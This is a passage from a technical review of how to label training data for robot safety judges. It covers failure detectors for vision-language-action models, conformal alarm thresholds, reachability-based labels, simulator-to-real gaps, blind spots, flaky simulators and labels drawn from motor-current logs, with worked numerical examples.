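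Training on hand labels alone gave worse results than training on whole-run labels for all three VLAs, although the hand labels were more accurate. For π0, the network trained on hand labels scored 79.9 on the three training tasks, close to the 82.8 with whole-run labels, but 61.8 on new tasks. With so few hand-labelled runs, the network probably learned what failure looks like on those three tasks and little that carries over to others. Whole-run labels contain many errors but cover all 90 training runs.

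Weak labels alone scored 30.7 for π0, well below the chance level of 50, so the detector usually ranked normal moments above failures. A likely reason is that π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, so its successive plans agree and the first signal stays low. π0-FAST more often swings its arm about, which raises the signals, and the weak labels scored 73.3 for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA often freezes, which should also produce low signals, yet its score was above 50.

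A score of 30.7 still contains information, because reversing the ranking would give 69.3. The network may already have learned to separate the two kinds of moment in the first stage, and then needed only a few accurate labels to learn which was which. Ma and colleagues did not test this directly.

Hand labelling uncertain runs instead of random ones added 12.2 points for π0 and 12.5 for π0-FAST. Part of this gain may come from having more failures to learn from, since at π0's overall failure rate, 14 to 23 random runs contain only about three or four.

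Starting from weak labels worked better than starting from whole-run labels for all three VLAs, by 10.4 points for π0. But the two starting points produce detectors that are uncertain about different runs, so the hand labels also differed. The better starting labels may therefore not account for the whole gain.

### Locating failures from run labels alone

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid moment labels altogether. They assume that a failed run contains at least one moment that looks worse than anything in a successful run. Their detector scores each moment between 0 and 1, and training penalises two things:

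- The highest score in a failed run does not exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
- Within a failed run, the average score after the estimated onset does not exceed the average before it by a second margin. The estimated onset is the moment at which the score rises most.

Suppose a failed run has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. With a margin of 1, the first penalty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training raises the 0.9 and lowers the 0.3. The biggest rise in the failed run is at the fourth moment. Its scores average 0.13 before that moment and 0.85 from then on. The gap of 0.72 is larger than the second margin of 0.5, so the second penalty is zero. Neither penalty forces the first three scores up, whereas copying the run's label to every moment would.

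The order of training matters because the estimated onset depends on the detector's own scores, which are meaningless at the start. Park and colleagues therefore use only the first penalty for the first 50 of 300 training rounds. Balanced accuracy was about 0.6 with the second penalty alone, while with both penalties it was 0.84 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

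Replacing the penalties with a copied run label, with everything else unchanged, lowered balanced accuracy by 19.4 percentage points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π0. This is good evidence that copying the label was harmful in this set-up. The penalty method had a smaller advantage over SAFE, which also copies run labels but trains differently. On unseen simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.834 against SAFE's 0.775 for OpenVLA, and 0.892 against 0.801 for π0. On unseen tasks with a real arm, it scored 0.914 against 0.797 in one set of tasks and 0.972 against 0.878 in another. SAFE did slightly better on the training tasks of the first set, with 0.992 against 0.966.

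These figures count an alarm anywhere in a failed run as correct, even if it comes long before the failure, so they do not show whether the detector finds the right moment. A separate timing measure gives more credit to earlier alarms, including premature ones. Park and colleagues found that their estimated onsets were close to those GPT-5.2 marked from video, but the model's marks also need checking.

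The method handles the normal opening of a failed run but not mistakes the robot corrects. In a successful run, the highest score often belongs to a hesitation or a missed grasp that the robot recovered from, and the first penalty lowers that score. If the same missed grasp leads to failure in another run, training raises its score.

### Setting the alarm threshold from successful runs

All three detectors produce scores, and someone has to decide which score should set off an alarm. All three teams use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful runs that were not used for training. Park and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

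1. On 30% of these runs, calculate the average score μₜ at each moment t and the typical spread σₜ around it, leaving out the most extreme runs.
2. For each remaining run, find its largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ, which is how far the score ever rose above the average, measured in units of the spread.
3. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these largest values are no higher than h.
4. Raise an alarm when sₜ reaches μₜ + hσₜ.

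The engineer chooses α, the largest share of successful runs that may set off an alarm. This limit holds if new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Park and colleagues average their main results over α = 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. At 0.20, a robot that succeeds at 20 tasks in a day could set off four false alarms. The procedure doesn't guarantee any limit on missed failures, because it uses no failed runs.

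Recovered mistakes can raise the threshold. Suppose α is 0.20, so about 20% of successful runs may set off a false alarm, and an engineer calibrates on 100 successful runs. In 70 of them the score never exceeds 0.3, and in the other 30 the robot misses a grasp, the score reaches 0.8, and the robot then recovers. About 80 runs have to stay below the threshold, so it must be above 0.8 at the moments when these misses occur. A failed run in which a missed grasp also scores 0.8 then sets off no alarm until something worse happens. If only 10 runs contained a recovered mistake, the threshold could stay near 0.3, because 10 false alarms would be within the permitted 20%.

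A detector trained on accurate moment labels is more exposed to this problem because it should give high scores to mistakes the robot recovers from. Ma and colleagues labelled such mistakes as failures but still calibrated on successful runs. Calibrating only on runs with no marked mistakes would lower the threshold, but the limit on false alarms would no longer cover successful runs that include a recovery.

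The limit on false alarms can also fail to hold on new tasks. *SAFE* calibrated its detector on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the limit in two of five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

### Labelling visible failures and computing the rest

Spilled sweets are much easier to recognise in a picture than the movement that made the spill unavoidable. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore ask people to label only visible failures. They recorded 1,300 runs in which a robot arm handled an open bag of sweets: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled sweets. They then marked by hand the images that showed a failure.

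A classifier learned from these marks to give each situation z a value ℓ(z), which is negative if the failure has already happened. A world model, trained on the same runs, predicted the next situation z′ for each possible action. From these two networks, a program estimated a safety value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach }.

V is negative if the failure is already visible or if every available action leads to a situation with a negative value. This is the look-ahead label from the earlier simulation experiments, with a learned model instead of a hand-built simulator. In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked two blocks. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier marked only the last image, at step 28, when they had fallen.

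Nakamura and colleagues could measure V's accuracy only on a simulated car with three state variables, where a program can calculate the correct answer. The simulator, rather than people, labelled the failures. V's F1 was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a version given the car's true state. V accepted 1.4% of unsafe states and rejected 2.7% of safe ones. The published F1 treats "safe" as the class to detect, and treating "unsafe" as that class gives about 0.95 from the same counts.

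Gaps in the recordings can make the computed labels wrong. When the team removed right turns from the car's training data, V marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. These are false-invalid labels, like those from a look-ahead test that leaves out a useful manoeuvre.

Nobody can calculate the correct label for the bag of sweets, so the evidence is how often sweets spilled. A controller the team had deliberately trained on unsafe lifts spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own. When V triggered a switch to a safer controller, sweets spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those only one sweet spilled. This suggests the labels were useful but does not give their error rate.

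### How close the robot is to failure

A label of "spilled" or "not spilled" does not record how near the robot came to a spill. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that classifiers trained on such labels give nearly the same high value to all safe situations, and that this value drops suddenly at the failure. The safety value calculated from these classifiers has the same shape, so a filter that compares several possible commands gets similar scores for all of them until the robot is close to failing.

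Asking people to estimate the distance to failure in every image would be slow, so the team kept the yes/no labels and changed the training. They paired safe examples with failed ones, took points between each pair in the world model's internal representation, and penalised the classifier if its value changed too steeply or too gently at those points. On a simulated car, the largest change in the classifier's value between successive moments fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. F1 was about the same, at 0.991 compared with 0.981.

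They then tested a robot that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag, in 60 trials per filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safe controller, smoothed values | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the command, ordinary values | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the command, smoothed values | 0% | 20% | 80% |

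Every filter prevented all spills, so the smoother values helped the robot finish its task but did not make it safer in this test. They helped only the filter that adjusts commands. A safety judge works like the switching filter, which stalled in 62% of trials even with the smoother values.

Smoother values could still help a judge by letting engineers add a safety margin. If almost every safe situation scores 1 and almost every failure scores −1, raising the required score from 0 to 0.2 changes few decisions. With smoothed values, the same change would reject more of the borderline commands. But the smoothed value changes evenly between examples in the world model's internal representation, so it may not reflect how close the sweets are to falling out.

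## Comparisons of simulators with the physical system

A label that is correct in a simulator can be wrong for the real machine. The simulator gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the physical system does. A simulator may use the wrong physics, leave out something that matters, or give different verdicts for the same input. A few measurements on the machine can correct a wrong braking figure, but measuring the brakes will not reveal that the simulator leaves out ambulances. One safety judge trained entirely in simulation has worked well on a real robot arm, but its published results compare average success rates, which do not show how often the simulator and the arm agreed on individual cases.

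### Weaker brakes than the simulator assumes

As in the theory section, suppose the simulator assumes the cart brakes at 5 m/s², but the real brakes manage only 4 m/s². Holding 4 m/s for half a second then gets a false-valid label if the cart starts between 3.6 m and 4.0 m from the wall. From 3.8 m, the real cart has 1.8 m left after the half second but needs 2.0 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

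The mislabelled band widens with the square of the speed, from 0.1 m at 2 m/s to 1.6 m at 8 m/s. Stronger brakes than assumed cause the opposite error. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the correct limit is 3.3 m, so outputs between 3.3 m and 3.6 m get false-invalid labels.

Adding more simulated examples only repeats the simulator's error. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 simulated examples in the band, all labelled valid, and 20 real ones, all correctly labelled invalid. The judge then learns a probability of invalidity of about 1% there (20 of 2,020). The transfer bound in the theory section therefore favours giving extra weight to real examples.

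Measuring the brakes is easier. If the cart takes 2.0 m to stop from 4 m/s on an open track, its deceleration is v²/(2d) = 16/4 = 4 m/s². The engineer can then correct the simulator and relabel every affected example without driving the cart at a wall. This works because one wrong number caused all the errors. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, a measurement from a cold cart will be wrong for its tenth stop in a row, and the simulator needs a model of brake temperature.

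### Features the simulator leaves out

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. A controller trained in it has never had to pull over for an ambulance, so on a real road it confidently keeps driving when one approaches. The longer version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), describes a controller that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a big white car. The two require different commands, and no amount of training in that simulator would teach the controller when to use each.

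They call a situation, as the controller perceives it, a blind spot if the controller's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. One accurate report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to prove a blind spot. Many reports of acceptable actions cannot rule one out, because they may all involve other big white vehicles that the controller can't distinguish from an ambulance.

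Suppose 2% of the vehicles that look like big white cars are ambulances. The chance that 50 encounters include no ambulance is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A 95% chance of meeting at least one requires 149 encounters. If someone labels the situation safe after 50 acceptable reports, the label is wrong even though every report was accurate.

An output can be valid even in a blind spot. In this example, continuing to drive is valid in 98% of the encounters, and a judge that rejects only above a 10% risk would accept it every time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a blind spot as a reason to ask a person for help, which makes sense if asking is easy and the error would be serious. However, asking for help at every big white vehicle would soon annoy the car's passengers.

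The method also works only if blind spots correlate with something the controller can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If ambulances looked like a random sample of all cars, the controller could not learn which encounters require help.

### Estimating which reports to trust

The reports have to come from a supervisor who perceives what the controller cannot, either a person or a machine with better sensors. The supervisor can judge each of the controller's actions, or can perform the task while a program compares the two sets of actions. Comparison takes less effort, but it marks harmless differences as errors. For example, if a person brakes the cart 5.0 m from the wall and the controller would have held its speed, the program marks an error even though both actions are valid.

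To combine conflicting reports, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates the correct labels and the reliability of the reports together:

1. For each situation, take the share of "unacceptable" reports as a first estimate of the probability that it is a blind spot.
2. From these estimates, calculate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe situations each produce an "unacceptable" report.
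3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each situation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the algorithm currently estimates that 10% of situations are blind spots, that a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" report 40% of the time, and that a safe situation does so 5% of the time. One situation has five reports, two of them "unacceptable". The probability that it is a blind spot is

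0.1 × 0.4² × 0.6³ / (0.1 × 0.4² × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.05² × 0.95³) ≈ 0.64.

A majority vote would label this situation safe, three reports to two. If only one of the five reports were "unacceptable", the probability would be 12%.

If the supervisor gives direct verdicts and makes no mistakes, a safe situation never produces an "unacceptable" report. The team's algorithm therefore sets the 5% to zero, so one such report is enough to establish a blind spot. Acceptable reports still lower the probability of a blind spot only gradually. Five of them lower it from 10% to 0.9% if a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" report 40% of the time, but only to 9.1% if it does so 2% of the time, as with the ambulance.

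The algorithm uses no checked labels. It assumes that reports are wrong at the same rates in all safe situations, so it can fail when the errors cluster. If a cautious driver always brakes 5.0 m from the wall, every comparison there shows a difference, and the algorithm will probably label holding speed at that distance as a blind spot.

### Blind spots in two video games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two video games, Catcher and FlappyBird. In Catcher, a paddle has to catch falling fruit. The controller trained on a version with only good fruit, then played one in which some fruit on the right-hand side was bad and carried a large penalty if the paddle was directly underneath. The controller could not distinguish good fruit from bad. This second version represented the real world, so the experiment involved no physical system. The supervisor was also a program, and it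 had access to the value of every action.

After aggregating the reports, the team trained a classifier to predict blind spots. The table gives its F1 score in situations the feedback did not cover. A strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted everything except serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations, direct verdicts | 0.99 | 0.70 |
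| Random situations, actions compared | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Corrections while the controller plays | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The source of the feedback mattered more than the accuracy of each report. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit, so demonstrations include hardly any data from close to it. A controller that chases all fruit often gets close to bad fruit, and a supervisor who corrects it sees those situations. Random sampling covers every situation, but nobody can put a real car into random situations on a motorway to collect feedback.

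Reviewing the demonstrations removed the reports that wrongly flagged harmless differences as blind spots, but the classifier's score fell from 0.27 to 0.15 because the review left too few reports of blind spots to learn from. The false reports had also made the controller cautious in places where caution helped. In FlappyBird with a lenient supervisor, a controller that never asked for help scored −316 on average. Asking whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot raised the controller's average to −125 when the classifier was trained on corrections and to −186 when it was trained on unreviewed demonstrations, but lowered it to −373 when it was trained on reviewed demonstrations.

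The 2020 version found that demonstrations by an imperfect player separated safe situations from blind spots better, because the player's feedback was more varied. It also proposed adding a few corrections to the demonstrations. For a physical machine, this suggests letting the controller drive under supervision for part of the data collection, if the supervisor can intervene in time.

### Simulators that give different verdicts

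Testing in simulation usually relies on the assumption that the same input always gives the same result (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Many driving simulators do not meet this assumption. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that inconsistent verdicts were common across two driving simulators and five test set-ups. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) also studied repeated runs. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), it found that one-third of scenarios in the widely used simulator CARLA were potentially inconsistent, with causes including bugs and the rendering engine.

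The share of test cases with inconsistent outcomes depends on the simulator and on what counts as a failure. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on how the team defined a failing test.

Only some of the causes of flaky test results in a simulator also exist on the physical machine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes for a simulated wheeled robot, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the program processes events, the varying speed of the neural controller and delays in messages between parts of the robot's software. A real robot also has message delays and a controller of varying speed, but its motion is not calculated, so it is not affected by rounding in the physics.

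A simulator can produce wrong labels if its delays don't occur in the physical system. Suppose the command to brake reaches the simulated cart's brakes up to 50 ms late, with every delay equally likely. At 4 m/s, this lengthens the stopping distance by up to 0.2 m. Holding speed 3.7 m from the wall is then safe only if the delay is at most 25 ms, which happens in half of the runs. If the real cart has the same delays, holding speed carries a 50% risk. If the delays occur only because the computer running the simulator is overloaded, holding speed is safe, and the half of the labels that call it unsafe are wrong.

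One run per example cannot show whether the verdict varies between runs, and a few reruns often miss the variation. If a scenario fails in 5% of runs, three runs give the same verdict 86% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each, so 59 runs of one scenario would take almost 13 hours. Labelling a half-second output takes less simulated time, though the simulator still has to recreate the starting state.

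The team that found 1% to 5% of cases to be inconsistent discarded them when it built its dataset. Discarding them is risky for a safety judge because inconsistent cases tend to lie near the boundary between valid and invalid. In the cart example, this would remove the examples between 3.6 m and 3.8 m, where they are most useful for training the judge. A judge tested on the remaining data would also appear more accurate than it is. An engineer can instead keep these examples and either store the share of runs that failed, rather than a single verdict, or label an output invalid if any run failed. Labelling it invalid after any failure causes false alarms if the failures come from a fault in the simulator.

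The cart simulator with the wrong braking figure can give the same wrong label at 3.8 m on every run, so consistent labels are not evidence that a simulator is accurate.

### Testing the same output in both places

A paired test runs the same controller from the same starting state in the simulator and on the machine, then compares the verdicts to show directly which labels are wrong. For the cart, the engineer can mark the wall's position with tape on the floor, so an invalid output sends the cart over the tape without causing damage.

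Paired tests can also correct an estimate that comes mostly from simulation. Suppose 10% of 10,000 simulated outputs are invalid. The engineer then tests another 100 outputs both in the simulator and on the machine. Three are invalid only on the machine, and one only in the simulator. The invalid rate in the paired tests is therefore two percentage points higher on the machine, so the corrected estimate is 12%.

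This estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 100 real tests and no simulator, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 260 real tests. The reduction in real tests depends on how closely the simulator agrees with them. If they disagreed on a third of the outputs, the simulator would add almost nothing.

The correction adjusts the overall rate but does not fix individual labels. The three false-valid labels may all come from the band between 3.6 m and 4.0 m, in which case the engineer should examine and relabel that band rather than add two percentage points everywhere.

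Published comparisons often don't report how often the simulator and the physical system agree. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving tests, mentions that drones behave differently in real and simulated tests, and between simulations, but gives no rate of agreement.

### TAIL-Safe, a judge trained in a reconstructed scene

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained a judge in a simulated copy of a robot's workplace and then used it on the real robot without further training. The robot was a Franka arm whose controller had learned from 45 human demonstrations per task. The two tasks were picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and moving an object into a bowl.

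They built the copy from 100 photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can render it from any viewpoint. This took about 20 minutes. They then ran the controller in the copy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30° and disturbing the arm's actions. About 40% of these runs failed.

Each moment of a run gets a score h between −1 and 1, which combines how well the camera can see the object, how familiar the image looks and how good a grasp the gripper could make. The label for moment t then also takes the future into account:

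yₜ = min(hₜ, 0.99 × yₜ₊₁),

where the last label is +1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. (Ahmed and Begum also give a version that uses only the lowest later h.) With the formula above, every moment of a failed run gets a negative label. A hundred steps before the end, the label is still at most −0.37. The formula therefore treats failed runs much like a whole-run label, and it is accurate only as a forecast of whether this particular controller will fail if nothing intervenes.

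A network learned these labels from the arm's state and the proposed action. On the robot, an action with a negative score triggers a correction. The program changes the action in small steps, up to ten of them, until the score is no longer negative. TAIL-Safe is thus a judge with a built-in repair, and the results measure both together:

| Task and setting | Runs | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
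|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Sweet, real | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Bowl, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Bowl, real | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The improvement on the real arm is far too large to be due to chance, so the simulated labels were useful. Fifty runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Some of the figures cannot be exact, because 25.0% of 50 runs and 23.3% of 200 are not whole numbers.

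Without TAIL-Safe, the simulated and real success rates differ by 5 points on one task and 3 on the other. This does not show that the simulator labels individual cases correctly. With success rates of 20% and 25%, the simulator and the arm could disagree on as few as 5% of starting positions or as many as 45%. If each succeeded 20% of the time and their outcomes were independent, they would still agree in 68% of cases.

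Ahmed and Begum name contact as the weak point of their simulated copy, or twin. It reproduces how the scene looks and how the arm moves, but not friction or contact forces. They observed "8% of grasp failures in reality that the twin predicted as successes". A judge that learned the twin's labels perfectly would accept those grasps. The 8% could be a share of the real failures or of all grasps.

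On held-out data, the judge accepted 0.84% of unsafe actions and rejected 1.58% of safe ones. These rates are measured against labels from the simulated copy, so they don't include the copy's own errors. Ahmed and Begum also limit their claims to the conditions they simulated. If an object moves more than 5 cm or turns more than 30°, the scores become unreliable.

### When the label reveals the source

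Engineers often record safe behaviour on the real machine but simulate dangerous behaviour to avoid causing accidents. If all valid examples come from the machine and all invalid ones from the simulator, a judge can learn to recognise the source instead of the danger. Suppose the cart's real motor-current readings fluctuate slightly, while the simulated ones are perfectly smooth. A judge that rejects only smooth readings will label every training example correctly, and will score 100% on test data that pairs source and label the same way. On the real cart, all readings fluctuate, so the judge will accept everything, including dangerous behaviour.

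In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with this pairing to teach robot controllers not to injure people. The safe half is 6,000 real clips from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. For the unsafe half, they used one model to add a hazard to other DROID images, such as a knife in place of a mug or a human hand where the robot was about to place an object. A second model then generated a video of the accident, and people checked the clips and removed implausible ones. As a result, only the unsafe clips, also 6,000 in number, have been through an image editor and a video generator.

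The team fine-tuned a controller called WoG to stay still in the unsafe scenes. On 1,200 test scenes, the share in which it moved fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. But every test scene was edited and hazardous, so a controller that had learned to stop at traces of editing would also do well, and one that never moved would get 0%, the best possible score.

After training, WoG still completed ordinary simulated tasks, though its success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1% in one test and from 46.9% to 43.8% in another. These tests don't rule out the possibility that it learned to stop when it detects traces of image editing, because their scenes had not been edited. The trained controller still moved in 18% of the scenes with an object about to fall, compared with 0.5% of those with a hand. Falling objects may be harder to recognise as a danger, or editing an image to move an object towards the edge of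 a table may leave fewer traces than inserting a hand.

A better test would include harmless edits. If the controller still freezes when the same model replaces the mug with a spoon, the controller has probably learned to detect editing. Yin and colleagues could also stage some physical hazards with a rubber knife and a dummy hand. The simplest way to prevent this problem in the training data is to have each source supply both labels. The simulated runs behind TAIL-Safe include both successes and failures, so its judge cannot infer the label from the source alone. Pacaud and colleagues created some of their failures by changing only the instruction, which leaves no trace in the images.

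### Rejected commands that nobody tries

A safety check during data collection can also tie labels to their source. Nakagawa and Kajiyama (2019) describe such a design in *Machine learning device that performs learning using simulation result*, a patent for the robot manufacturer Fanuc first filed in Japan in April 2016. A robot arm picks parts out of a cage. A neural network processes sections of a depth image to select the place where a grasp is most likely to succeed. A simulator then checks the movement for problems such as contact with the cage.

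If the simulator finds a problem with the command, the arm does not move, and the network that proposed the command receives the label "bad". If it finds none, the arm carries out the command, and a camera or other sensor determines whether the result was good or bad. The labels are used to train this network, but the same data could train a separate judge.

This design corrects false-valid labels but not false-invalid ones. If the cart's simulator overestimates the brakes, it approves holding speed at 3.8 m, the cart hits the wall, and the real result corrects the label. If the simulator assumes braking of 4 m/s² when the real brakes reach 5 m/s², it rejects the same output. The cart then never carries out that output, so the false-invalid label stays in the data however long the cart operates. Driving records have a related problem, because they lack the outcomes of commands that the car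 did not carry out.

The network's input determines whether it can also recognise the source of a label. In the patent's first version, all examples use images from the real camera, so an image does not reveal where its label came from. In the second version, rejected commands come with data from inside the simulator and executed commands with data from the machine, so every example with simulator data is labelled bad, as in the example of the smooth motor current.

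The patent includes an option that could reduce the problem, although its stated purpose is to limit damage. The check can return an intermediate result for commands that might cause contact, and the arm then carries them out more slowly. Some doubtful commands would then get labels from the physical arm. A slow attempt is a good way to find out whether an arm's path touches the cage, but it would show little about the cart, because a cart at 2 m/s can stop where one at 4 m/s cannot. An engineer would have to run a sample of the cart's rejected outputs at full speed in a protected place, such as the track with the taped line.

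### Randomised physics and combined simulators

If nobody knows the real braking figure, the engineer can vary it between simulated runs, a method called domain randomisation that is common in training controllers. For a judge, this replaces a confident wrong label with a probability. The table shows the results for the real cart, which brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 4.0 m to stop. The judge sees only distance and speed, and rejects outputs with more than a 10% risk. Every braking figure within a given range is equally likely.

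| Simulated braking (m/s²) | Judge rejects below | Error on the real cart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 3.60 m | Misses from 3.60 to 4.0 m |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 3.74 m | Misses from 3.74 to 4.0 m |
| 3.5 to 5.5 | 4.16 m | False alarms from 4.0 to 4.16 m |
| 2 to 6 | 5.33 m | False alarms from 4.0 to 5.33 m |

A range that leaves out the real value still causes misses, and a very wide range causes many false alarms. The method works better if the judge's input includes some recent braking, because the training data then include sensor readings produced by weak brakes.

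Randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains. If the simulator has no ambulances, varying the brakes, lighting and road surface will not add one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in the 2020 version that such methods also assume that the controller's inputs are sufficient for the task. Even if someone adds an ambulance, the judge still needs an input that distinguishes it from a white car.

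Another remedy is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) combines the results of different driving simulators and prioritizes tests on which they agree, because those tests are likely to be more reliable. This is sound if the simulators' errors are unrelated. For example, if two simulators are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, they agree on 82% of cases, and only 1.2% of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

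But simulators often share assumptions. If both take the braking figure from the same data sheet, they agree on every case between 3.6 m and 4.0 m, and both are wrong. Keeping only the cases where they agree also removes many examples near the boundary, as discarding inconsistent examples does. It is more useful to test the outputs they disagree on with the real machine, since at least one simulator must be wrong about each.

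## Evidence from recorded machine behaviour

A recording of a real machine has no simulator gap, because its friction, brakes and loads are the real ones. But an engineer has to turn its readings into labels. The same rise in motor current can have several causes, and a small timing error can link a collision to the wrong command. A recording also shows the result of only one command at each moment, so a dangerous command that happened to end well looks safe.

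### What motor readings reveal

A motor that has to follow a set path draws more current when something resists the movement, so the position readings can look normal while the current does not. Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2023), in *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*, recorded many such cases on an industrial arm that picks up a can from a conveyor belt. When they strapped foam around a joint to imitate dirt or wear, the motor needed more torque for the same movement. When the arm dropped the can, the fourth joint's position, speed and current showed no visible change, but its torque sensor measured a brief oscillation and then a lower torque.

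One reading seldom identifies the cause. Suppose the cart has a mass of 20 kg and 4 N of friction, and its motor delivers 6 N per ampere. Speeding up at 1 m/s² takes 24 N, or 4.0 A. An extra load, cold grease or a collision with a light box can each add 10 N and raise the current to 5.7 A:

| Condition | Speeding up at 1 m/s² | Steady speed | Slowing at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.0 A | 0.7 A | −2.7 A |
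| 10 kg of extra load | 5.7 A | 0.7 A | −4.3 A |
| Cold grease (10 N more friction) | 5.7 A | 2.3 A | −1.0 A |
| Pushing a box that resists with 10 N | 5.7 A | 2.3 A | −1.0 A |

A negative current means the motor is braking. A second reading at steady speed identifies the load. The grease and the box produce the same current throughout, but the grease resists from the start of the run and resists less as it warms, while the box starts to resist suddenly.

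The correct label can depend on the cause. Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s, 4.0 m from the wall, and the controller proposes to hold speed for half a second. With the extra load, the same braking force slows the cart at only 3.3 m/s², so it needs 4.4 m to stop and the output is invalid. With cold grease, the extra friction helps it stop within 3.5 m, so the output is valid. *FactoryBench* (2026), a set of test questions about industrial machines, also includes questions about the most likely cause of a stream of sensor readings. The correct response is to clear soft obstructions from the robot's path for one stream and to enter an extra axis weight in the robot's settings for another.

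Energy is power added up over time, so it shows slow changes better than short events. At 4 m/s, the cart uses an extra 400 joules over ten seconds because of the grease, but only an extra 2 joules when it touches the box for 0.05 seconds.

Treating any rapid change in motor current as a collision works if nothing else can change the current. *Developing Micro DC-Brushless Motor Driver and Position Control for Fiber Positioners* (2014) uses this rule for small motors that position optical fibres in a telescope, which run at constant speed with a constant load. The rule would cause many false alarms on a cart that speeds up, brakes and carries different loads. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) uses a more general method, which predicts the current that the movement should need and subtracts it from the measured current. A large difference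 suggests a collision, but an unexpected load or cold grease also produces a large difference if the prediction leaves it out.

### Turning a log into a training example

A log usually comes from several devices, each with its own clock and sampling rate. An engineer can turn it into training examples in four steps:

1. Put all the readings on one clock.
2. Cut out a window of sensor history that ends when the controller proposes the command.
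3. Follow the recording forwards to find the command's effect.
4. Label the command from a sensor or event that is independent of the readings the judge receives.

If the window in step 2 is too long, short events can drop out of the data. For *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) collected 14,847 real and 41,744 simulated runs of industrial machines, including their own recordings of two robot arms, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10. To train a network to recognise the stages of a pick-and-place task, they cut the runs into windows of 64 readings and required one stage to fill at least 60% of a window. Their UR3 test recordings have 49 readings per second, so a stage had to last about 0.8 s to qualify. Five of the ten stages lasted only about 0.7 s and are therefore missing from the test data. A contact that lasts 0.2 s would be lost in the same way.

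A slow log can miss a contact. Some of the UR3 recordings have only one reading every 127 ms. A contact that affects the current for 50 ms can fall between two readings, and the command that caused it then gets a false-valid label.

In step 3, the effect may come after the controller has sent other commands. A cart moving at a steady 4 m/s hits a wall 3.0 m away after 0.75 s, during the next half-second command. The engineer therefore has to work backwards from the collision, using the recorded distances and that cart's measured braking, to find the first command that left too little room to stop.

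Step 4 prevents the label from repeating the errors of the judge's own sensors. If a program records a contact whenever the current exceeds 5 A, it records false contacts when cold grease raises the current. A test that uses the same rule then counts the judge's false alarms as correct. A pressure pad, a bumper switch or a camera makes different mistakes, so comparing its readings with the current can reveal the false labels.

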